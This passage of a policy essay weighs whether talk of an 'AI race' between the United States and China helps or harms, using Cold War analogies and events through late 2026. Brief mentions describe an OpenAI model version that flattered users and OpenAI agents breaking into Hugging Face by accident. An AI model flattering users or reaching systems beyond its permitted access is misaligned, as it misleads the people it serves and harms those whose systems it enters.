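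The agencies could monitor Soviet test flights, so they knew roughly what the missile could do, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building or where it was putting them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on both points was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too serious to leave them out.

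Some of the evidence suggested a small force. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to complete 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but it had completed only 25. The panel concluded that this was not a crash programme, though it still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. CIA analysts calculated that a large force might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody found signs of them. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

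To the Air Force, this meant that American spies were missing the evidence. That was possible, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. But British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and forecast the number of Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the evidence did not force the Americans into their mistake. (The British did worse on shorter-range missiles.)

The services' interests probably affected their forecasts. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a big Soviet missile force, predicted the biggest one. The Army and Navy predicted the smallest and came closest to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so low forecasts suited them too. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by Bird and Bird that the CIA published with its declassified files, says the services believed these forecasts would affect their share of the defence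 budget.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. That October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Intelligence estimates supported him, though he preferred the Air Force's figures to those he heard from the Eisenhower administration.

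Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

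Correcting the mistake was politically difficult. Until January 1960, the Pentagon had given Congress figures for what the Soviet Union *could* build. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, then began to present what it probably *would* build, and said there was no gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson responded with a hearing into why the "yardstick" had changed. The new method was better, but it looked like a trick to senators who already believed in the gap.

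### What the satellites found, and what the United States built

The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Photographs from the following summer were clearer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then and had never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

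The American response was already well under way. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the Soviet launches of 1957. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara gave the results: 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers.

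Talk of a gap cannot explain all of this. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and American bombers were vulnerable on their airfields. Polaris was in development before Sputnik. The CIA history says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and mostly blames the Soviet launches and public comparisons of the two countries' programmes. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the agency had estimated.

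The build-up looks most suspicious after September 1961. By then officials knew that the gap favoured the United States, yet the missile force kept growing for years. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had been making different estimates. But ignorance cannot explain decisions he made after the photographs came in. In his 1967 speech he gave another explanation, that a country should plan for the "worst plausible case". A government that follows this rule will not cut its forces much just because one frightening estimate turns out to be wrong.

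### Did the Soviet Union race in reply?

Soviet launchers increased from 4 in mid-1961 to 91 in mid-1963, and in the 1970s the Soviet missile force overtook the American one. It looks as if Americans, by racing against an imaginary Soviet force, caused the Soviets to build a real one.

The dates count against that explanation for the early increase. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which NATO called the SS-6, while they developed better ones. The SS-6 was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Its smaller successor, the SS-7, was ready for testing by October 1960, when one exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. So even before Kennedy won the election, the Soviet Union was going to build more missiles in 1962 and 1963, though the American build-up may have affected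 how many.

Khrushchev made a faster and more dangerous reply in 1962, when he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If the shortage mattered, the American build-up helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, but by making Khrushchev look for a shortcut rather than by drawing him into a race.

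People have long argued about whether the later Soviet build-up was a case of "action and reaction", the idea that each side arms mainly because the other does. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) credits the best definition of this idea to McNamara's 1967 speech, in which he condemned the nuclear arms race and also endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China.

Costlow, Peters and Balzer argue in *A Misleading Metaphor* (2023) that this idea fits the Cold War badly. A classified RAND study, completed in 1973, found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other only occasionally and slowly, and in such varied ways that no general theory could cover their reactions. An official American history, finished in 1981, also found the reactions slow and selective. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials told interviewers that their build-up was caused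 mainly by an effort to keep weapons design and production steady. China did not try to match either superpower and kept a small nuclear force for half a century.

All three authors work at institutions that favour a strong nuclear force, and they want the United States to be ready to enlarge its own. But their evidence does not depend on that, and it counts against the view that American alarm created the Soviet arsenal. If Soviet factories produced missiles partly to stay busy, speeches in Washington would have had little effect on their output.

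Costlow and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the evidence does not rule out a reaction. A missile force takes years to design and build, so even a frightened government would react slowly. Costlow and colleagues also quote Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s, who said, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." This is a poor summary of the decade before he spoke. The United States had stopped adding launchers, but it was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, so Soviet planners had no reason to see a cut.

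Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, showed that after exaggerating the Soviet threat during the missile gap, American analysts began to underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. He thought people had drawn a general rule from one embarrassing mistake while analysts were making the opposite one.

The missile gap is good evidence that a false alarm can lead the country that believes it to speed up, but much weaker evidence that its rival then speeds up too.

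### The German bomb

The fear was more reasonable in the case of the atomic bomb. Germany had excellent physicists and had started a war of conquest. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger in 1939, and most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb wanted to make sure Hitler did not get one first.

Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and mistakenly believed they were in a race. Belfield and Ruhl still think the American scientists were "surely right" to sprint that year, given how little they knew.

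By the end of 1944, fear of a German bomb could no longer justify the Manhattan Project. That November, an Allied intelligence mission in newly liberated Strasbourg seized a leading German physicist's papers, which showed that Germany was far from having a bomb and had not even built a working reactor. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, learned at about this time that Germany had given up. He resigned and left for Britain in December. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

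Rotblat later recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but worried about their careers. He also remembered hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The project took 0.4% of American economic output that year.

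This case comes close to showing domestic momentum at work, since officials learned that their rival was not racing and carried on regardless. But they also had a new weapon almost ready and a war with Japan still to win, which is enough to explain why they finished it. The case does show that a project can continue after the fear that justified it has gone, if somebody finds another use for it.

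In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern argues that the project's leaders should have asked at this point what they would do once they had the bomb, because their success would immediately make other countries want one. He likewise asks people who want to win a race to AGI what they would do with a lead of a year or two. Truman's government still had to decide what to do with the bomb after it was built. It had a monopoly for four years and then faced a nuclear-armed rival.

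The Soviet Union was the country that reacted. Its spies told it about the American project, and Stalin made the small Soviet programme an urgent priority after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Belfield and Ruhl argue that without the American sprint, the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and could not have built a bomb so quickly.

So a mistaken belief about Germany helped start a race with the Soviet Union, but rhetoric had almost nothing to do with it. The scientists expressed their fears in private letters and secret meetings, and Germany never heard them. Stalin was responding to a bomb that had destroyed a city, which would have alarmed him even if no American had spoken of a race.

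### Rivals that were real

People who doubt that a race is under way can also be wrong. In May 1961 Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. When Americans landed there in 1969, Soviet officials falsely claimed that their country had never been trying to, and a number of Western commentators believed them. Some concluded that the United States had spent billions of dollars on a race with no other competitor.

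The Soviet government approved a Moon landing in 1964. Its N1 rocket failed in all four of its test launches between 1969 and 1972, and officials concealed the programme until 1989. American intelligence had known about it for years from satellite photographs of the launch site, but these were secret, so the public could not tell whether the Soviets were racing to the Moon.

The Moon race is a reason to be cautious about inferring from Chinese public statements that China is not racing to AGI. It is also the best historical example of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, which is that talk of a race could start one. Kennedy described space as a contest between freedom and tyranny when he declared the goal of landing a person on the Moon. At the time, the Soviet Union had plans for lunar flights but no approved programme to land a person. It adopted one three years later, in 1964, largely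 because the Americans had.

Even here, it is hard to say that words caused the race. Kennedy's speech came with a budget, and by 1964 the United States was building rockets, launch pads and spacecraft, so Soviet leaders could see that it meant to go to the Moon. If Congress had refused to pay, they might well have decided not to fund a landing of their own. Even after the speech, Kennedy tried to turn the race into a joint effort, proposing in 1963 that the two countries go to the Moon together.

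Biological weapons are a harder case for critics of race rhetoric. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian government admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued.

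American talk of a race can't explain the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the United States had publicly given up such weapons. In the terms of the trust dilemma, the Soviet Union raced alone while the United States held back. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still working on biological weapons in secret. If that belief was widespread, the Soviet programme was partly a response to an imaginary rival, like the American build-up during the missile gap. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected the belief.

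The United States could tolerate being wrong about Soviet biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up its only protection because it trusted a rival's promise would be taking a much bigger risk.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. That October the White House released a report on the future of AI and a strategy for AI research. AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and two months later China's State Council published its national AI plan.

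Commentators often describe AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", and it probably did influence the plan. Go originated in China more than 2,000 years ago, and the matches gave officials a vivid reason to care about a technical subject. The American papers may have influenced the plan as well. Its opening describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a national strategy for the major developed countries.

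Neither influence fully explains the plan. China had issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, before the American papers, and its leaders had been trying for years to move the economy from cheap manufacturing to advanced technology. Some plan was likely even without AlphaGo, though it might have been less ambitious.

It is also doubtful that this was a reaction to race rhetoric. AlphaGo was a technical achievement, and DeepMind built it to advance research and win at Go, not to defeat China. The White House papers were mostly about research funding, jobs, fairness and safety. If they alarmed Beijing, a government can provoke a rival by publishing a competent plan, without using the language of a race.

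The plan then affected Americans more than the American papers had probably affected China. Americans repeatedly quoted its goal of leading the world by 2030. Obsolete points out that the plan also called for more comprehensive AI laws and a system of ethical norms by then, which received much less attention. This selective quotation is part of why people took a plan for industry and regulation as evidence that China was racing.

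Talk of a gap returned as well. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" with China. American companies then had far more computing power than Chinese ones, just as the United States had been ahead in missiles in 1960. Two years earlier, Belfield and Ruhl had complained of warnings about an "AI gap" and cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI is easy to fake. A country could pretend to have an impressive system, as Khrushchev pretended to have missiles, and lead its rivals to spend heavily on something that may not be possible.

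### How China responded to American actions

China's clearest reactions have been to things the United States did. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by the American chipmaker Micron, and that summer it introduced its own export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. A year later it set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its semiconductor industry, roughly as much as its two previous funds combined.

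China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and the first of those funds dates from 2014. But the controls made self-sufficiency more urgent. A Chinese company can ignore an American senator's speech, but if it can no longer buy the chips it needs, it has to find another supplier, make do with less or leave the business.

This reaction was not necessarily a step towards a race to AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on ever larger models. She thinks China's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy suits its strengths, including strong industry and plentiful sector-specific data. So the controls may have sped up competition in chipmaking while making it harder for China to compete in building giant models.

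Talk of a race helped to produce the controls, and so contributed indirectly to the reaction to them. Some of the officials behind the controls believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate the world. But the controls also had an ordinary military purpose, since advanced chips are useful for designing weapons and breaking codes. An administration that gave no thought to AGI might still have introduced a milder version.

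Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. Officials reportedly worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them and use them in negotiations. They had in mind Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. The advice was therefore largely a response to another American action. It could still make a race more likely, because researchers who never meet find it harder to learn what the other side is doing.

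Chinese companies have also invested more. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing and AI over three years. OpenAI and its partners had announced plans for $500 billion of American data centres a month earlier, so Alibaba may have been trying to keep up. But DeepSeek's R1 had also just shown Chinese customers what a domestic model could do, and a cloud company that expects demand to grow will build data centres even if it has no foreign rivals.

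In 2026, Beijing reportedly pushed to match Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds security flaws. This is better evidence of a government reaction, because the push followed one American system and aimed at the same capability. But here too the trigger was the system itself, which would have worried any government with computers to protect, however Anthropic had described it.

### How China responded to American words

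Chinese officials hear American race rhetoric. On 14 September 2026, the day after Trump told reporters that whoever won the AI race would win, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered questions about Amodei's call for a slowdown. Chen reported in the state-run Global Times that Guo said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hold back global AI governance. Chen also quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who thought the American fear of rivals catching up was pushing safety aside and warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages".

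The article is evidence that Beijing wants to appear as the responsible power and to make American safety proposals look like a way to keep China behind. It provides little evidence of why China builds the AI systems it does, because a government would publish such an article whether it had no interest in a race or was racing in secret. The article also quotes an industry analyst as saying that the United States will not constrain China's progress, which fits either possibility.

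A remark made in Shanghai in July 2025 is more revealing but harder to check. Samm Sacks of New America was there for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

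Race rhetoric can do harm even if it doesn't persuade the Chinese government to pursue AGI. Someone in Beijing who proposes a burdensome safety rule has to convince colleagues that China can bear the burden. If the American government has just announced that it intends to dominate, those colleagues can easily reply that the rule would make China fall behind. American opponents of regulation make the same argument about China, so each country's rhetoric can weaken the position of cautious people in the other.

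But this is one unnamed participant's remark, which reached the public through Sacks and then a journalist. The participant may have been repeating a view that suited the Chinese government, which tends to blame Washington for obstacles to cooperation. The Action Plan also set out policies, so the participant's colleagues may have been reacting to those as well as to its first line.

China's next steps do not suggest that the cautious side lost badly. Within days Beijing published its own action plan for the global governance of AI, and that September its cyberspace regulator issued the safety framework with the warning about AI competing with humanity for control. These documents created few binding duties, so supporters of guardrails may have lost arguments over stricter rules that never became public. Interviewing the drafters, or comparing versions of the framework from before and after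 July 2025, could show whether that happened.

Something similar has happened to people in the United States who want to cooperate. In 2026, at an event on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta has funded, claimed that a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign was trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it".

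The following week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI despite the accusations, with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. A senior official who talks like that can still negotiate with Beijing, because nobody is likely to accuse him of being soft on China. A scientist or a junior official is less protected from that charge, and may decide that meeting a Chinese colleague is not worth the trouble.

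## Is there a case for race rhetoric, and what could replace it?

Tough talk about a race may sometimes help a politician cooperate, as it may have helped Scott Bessent. Defenders of race rhetoric can make larger claims for it, which critics need to answer while offering a better alternative.

### The defence at its strongest

The rivalry is at least partly real, as Beijing's reported push to match Mythos suggests. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) wants to abandon the arms race metaphor but grants that dismissing the competition would be naive.

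An early warning also does less harm than a late surprise. Secure data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late to respond. A rival can also hide what it is doing for a long time, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

Competition also raises money and attention. Congress paid for the Moon landings because it feared the Soviet Union, and an appeal to scientific curiosity would probably not have raised as much. Some of the money that fear of China raises could go to safety research.

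Finally, a lead may give a country time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued. Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping a lead relies on this. If all these points are right, a country that keeps quiet about the race still faces the race's dangers but is unprepared for them.

### Kreps's argument for speed

Most advocates of racing accept that speed is risky but think losing would be worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argued that speed could itself make the world safer. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection.

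Kreps begins with the security dilemma, which she thinks AI makes worse because much of its progress is in private code and datasets that outsiders can't see. She therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everybody expects AGI but nobody knows how close anyone is to it. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. She argues that getting through this zone sooner would leave fewer chances for a fatal misjudgement.

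Kreps also thinks AGI could help keep the peace afterwards, as a forecasting tool rather than a weapon. A government considering a blockade could simulate how its rival would interpret the move and what might follow. Rival governments would keep their own systems but agree on assumptions and ways of testing them, so they would at least expect similar consequences from the same act.

Her argument depends on the uncertain period being long, and she assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, speeding up would remove very little uncertainty.

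Another difficulty is that hurrying through the uncertain period may raise the yearly risk enough to cancel the benefit of shortening it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 2% chance of a disastrous misjudgement. Over 20 years the total risk is about 33%, and cutting the period to 10 years reduces it to 18%. But if hurrying doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the total over those 10 years is about 34%, roughly the same as over the original 20.

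Whether hurrying would raise the yearly risk depends largely on how much rivals can see of each other's progress. Kreps assumes "moderate" transparency, in which governments and companies can follow test results, computing power and other signs of progress. This assumption seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because moving faster doesn't make progress easier to see. Satellite photographs ended the missile gap scare, which building missiles faster would not have done. A race also gives developers a reason to hide their progress, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its own may lose out to one that doesn't.

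Brundage objects that haste causes accidents directly. AI companies typically reported outside safety tests lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for months. He concedes that better procedures explain some of the change. But better procedures should also have led companies to fix more of the known faults before release, and he points out that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

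Kreps does not defend race rhetoric. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", which is how she says people currently describe the race.

### Competing without calling it a race

A government can protect model weights, restrict chip exports and pay for research without saying it is in a race, so officials who decide to compete still have to decide how to talk about it.

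The case for competing also has several parts. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to get it is still the best policy once rivals have reacted.

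Someone could accept the first two claims and doubt the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, both could race as hard as they can and end up in an armed standoff with better weapons. The word "race" lets a speaker assume all four claims at once.

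The word "race" can add political support. As Samm Sacks observed, Washington will approve almost anything with "China" attached, but that includes copyright exemptions as well as safety research. Support can also disappear when the race ends. After the first Moon landing, NASA cancelled three planned landings, and a safety programme that Congress had funded to beat China could be cancelled too.

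Likewise, a lead gives a developer time for safety only if the developer is willing to use up that lead. Race rhetoric makes that difficult, because slowing down looks like losing. Brundage adds that the leading companies are far from able to stop sophisticated states from stealing their models, so a lead may be shorter than it appears.

If, as the framing experiments suggest, the word "race" has only a small effect on opinion, it probably does less harm than critics fear and raises less money than defenders hope.

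### False alarms and missed ones

Defenders can reply that a false alarm only wastes money, while a country that fails to notice a real race could lose its independence. The table gives invented losses for three policies, assuming officials think there is a 20% chance that a rival is racing.

| | Rival not racing | Rival racing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Take quiet precautions | 5 | 55 | 15 |
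| Launch a crash programme | 10 | 40 | 16 |

Quiet precautions might include securing model weights, watching a rival's chip orders and drawing up plans for a faster programme. Here they do slightly better than the crash programme, and doing nothing is the worst choice. If the chance that a rival is racing were above 25%, the crash programme would be the best of the three. So the defenders are right that officials should sometimes act before they have proof.

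But this calculation assumes that the alarm doesn't affect the chance of a rival racing, just as a hurricane warning doesn't affect the chance of a hurricane. If the crash programme itself raises the chance of a rival racing from 20% to 40%, its expected loss rises to 22, which is worse than doing nothing.

The real costs are much harder to estimate. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in one blow, or defend itself perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a country that came second would lose money and influence but could still deter an invasion, so a missed alarm would cost less than race rhetoric suggests. (He worries more about AGI helping small groups to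 make weapons of mass destruction.)

Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless might attack first. A false alarm could then start a war as well as waste money.

### The critics' own difficulty

Critics of race rhetoric keep using its language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh put "AI race" in their title, and the Cambridge essays of 2026 appeared in an anthology called *Reimagining the Arms Race*. The linguist George Lakoff has long argued that denying a frame also brings it to mind. Critics can hardly avoid naming what they criticise, but officials announcing new hospital software need not mention a race, even to deny that there is one.

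A more serious problem is that the claim "China is not racing" can go out of date. The 2025 Wire China essay made this claim in its title, and the evidence at the time supported it. By the following summer, at least one Chinese company seemed to be racing. That weakened the case of anyone who had defended safety rules on the grounds that China wasn't racing, although the rules were just as useful as before. It would be safer to date such claims, specify whether they concern companies or the government, and state what evidence would change them.

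The 2018 argument against race rhetoric is less vulnerable because it applies whether or not there is a race. It still needs to allow for a rival that exploits restraint. Talk of cooperation can also serve a national interest. Chinese state media, for example, use it to dismiss American safety proposals.

### What people could say instead

A replacement should describe AI accurately and persuade people who now respond to talk of a race. It should also acknowledge real conflicts of interest.

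Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared good that countries could develop together for everyone's benefit, and wanted AI researchers to help change how people talk about it. This description fits a program that detects cancer, since a patient in Shanghai loses nothing when one in Chicago recovers, but it fits a cyberweapon poorly. It also may not persuade people, since the Hawking article in GovAI's experiment made a similar appeal and had little effect. Researchers can correct false claims about what a rival's systems do, and officials might believe them, but many researchers work for the competing companies.

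Some of the Cambridge essays compare AI to other industries and contests. According to Computer Weekly, Martha Lane Fox offers aviation as a model because airlines and manufacturers treat safety as a shared discipline. The comparison is useful because aviation companies share this discipline while still competing. But rivalry can weaken safety even in aviation. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX in response to a new Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays, prefers the Space Race as an analogy because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. It's an odd choice for a critic of race rhetoric, but it shows that rivals can agree on rules while they are still competing.

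Turbov draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. The bodies share priorities such as accountability, data protection and help for workers, although he and his colleagues had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. They differ over methods. For example, ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Pacific trade forum APEC stresses that human officials should have the final say. Turbov calls such rules "functionally equivalent" and thinks countries could recognise each other's without making them identical.

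This is a good account of cooperation that the US–China story leaves out. But priorities are easier to agree on than to enforce, and the ones Turbov lists do not include limits on the most powerful models. "Equivalence" can also hide a conflict. Chinese regulators check chatbots for forbidden political content as well as for safety, and somebody would have to decide whether such a check is equivalent to an independent audit.

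For countries other than the two supposed racers, adoption may be the most persuasive alternative. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle compares AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. She writes that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for customers, but that treating countries the same way is misleading. The arms race metaphor leads other governments to think they must choose a side, when they would do better to find out which foreign suppliers they depend on and how to reduce the risk. She cites Vietnam, which supports a domestic AI company and research on local-language models but also works with foreign partners.

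Coyle acknowledges the conflict over supply, describing how the United States uses its control of infrastructure to punish other countries. But she dismisses talk of superintelligence within a year as "fanciful", and a government that thinks only about adoption may neglect the danger of AI that nobody can control. Adoption can also become another race. RAND already lists it as one, and China has set percentage targets for it.

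Talk of shared danger deals with that risk directly. It is accurate if an AI that escaped human control would threaten every country, whoever built it. The Musk article's effect in GovAI's experiment is some evidence that such talk persuades people. But countries that share a danger can still disagree about who should slow down. The country in the lead would like to freeze the contest where it is, while its rival would like to catch up first. Governments can also use fear to justify secrecy as readily as cooperation.

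### The US–China dialogue as a test

The American and Chinese governments began trying a version of this in September 2026. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

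After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government used almost the same words but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The two governments evidently could agree on a task without agreeing on its name, but a name that treats all AI as superintelligence makes it harder to tell which systems they mean.

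Both governments expected another exchange in November. 周 gave the date as 27 November in Taiwan's United Daily News. A brief search did not show whether the officials met that day or what they decided.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's official news agency reported a similar but less specific statement from Xi, that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military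 AI* (2026) notes. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

The incident channel may be the most useful result. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that it wasn't under attack. The channel would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without anybody building AI faster. But the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the channel's value depends on what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end.

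Race rhetoric did not prevent any of this, so the claim that it makes cooperation unthinkable is too strong. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" on the day he announced the guardrails. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met.

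Some race rhetoric may make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve them. If so, boasting about a lead may do less harm than warning of imminent defeat, a difference that critics of race rhetoric tend to overlook.

However, nothing the two governments have agreed so far would make either slow down. The same was true of the Outer Space Treaty, which both superpowers signed in 1967 while still racing to the Moon. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a bigger commitment than their agreements so far, because each side might have to reveal something about what its own models can do.
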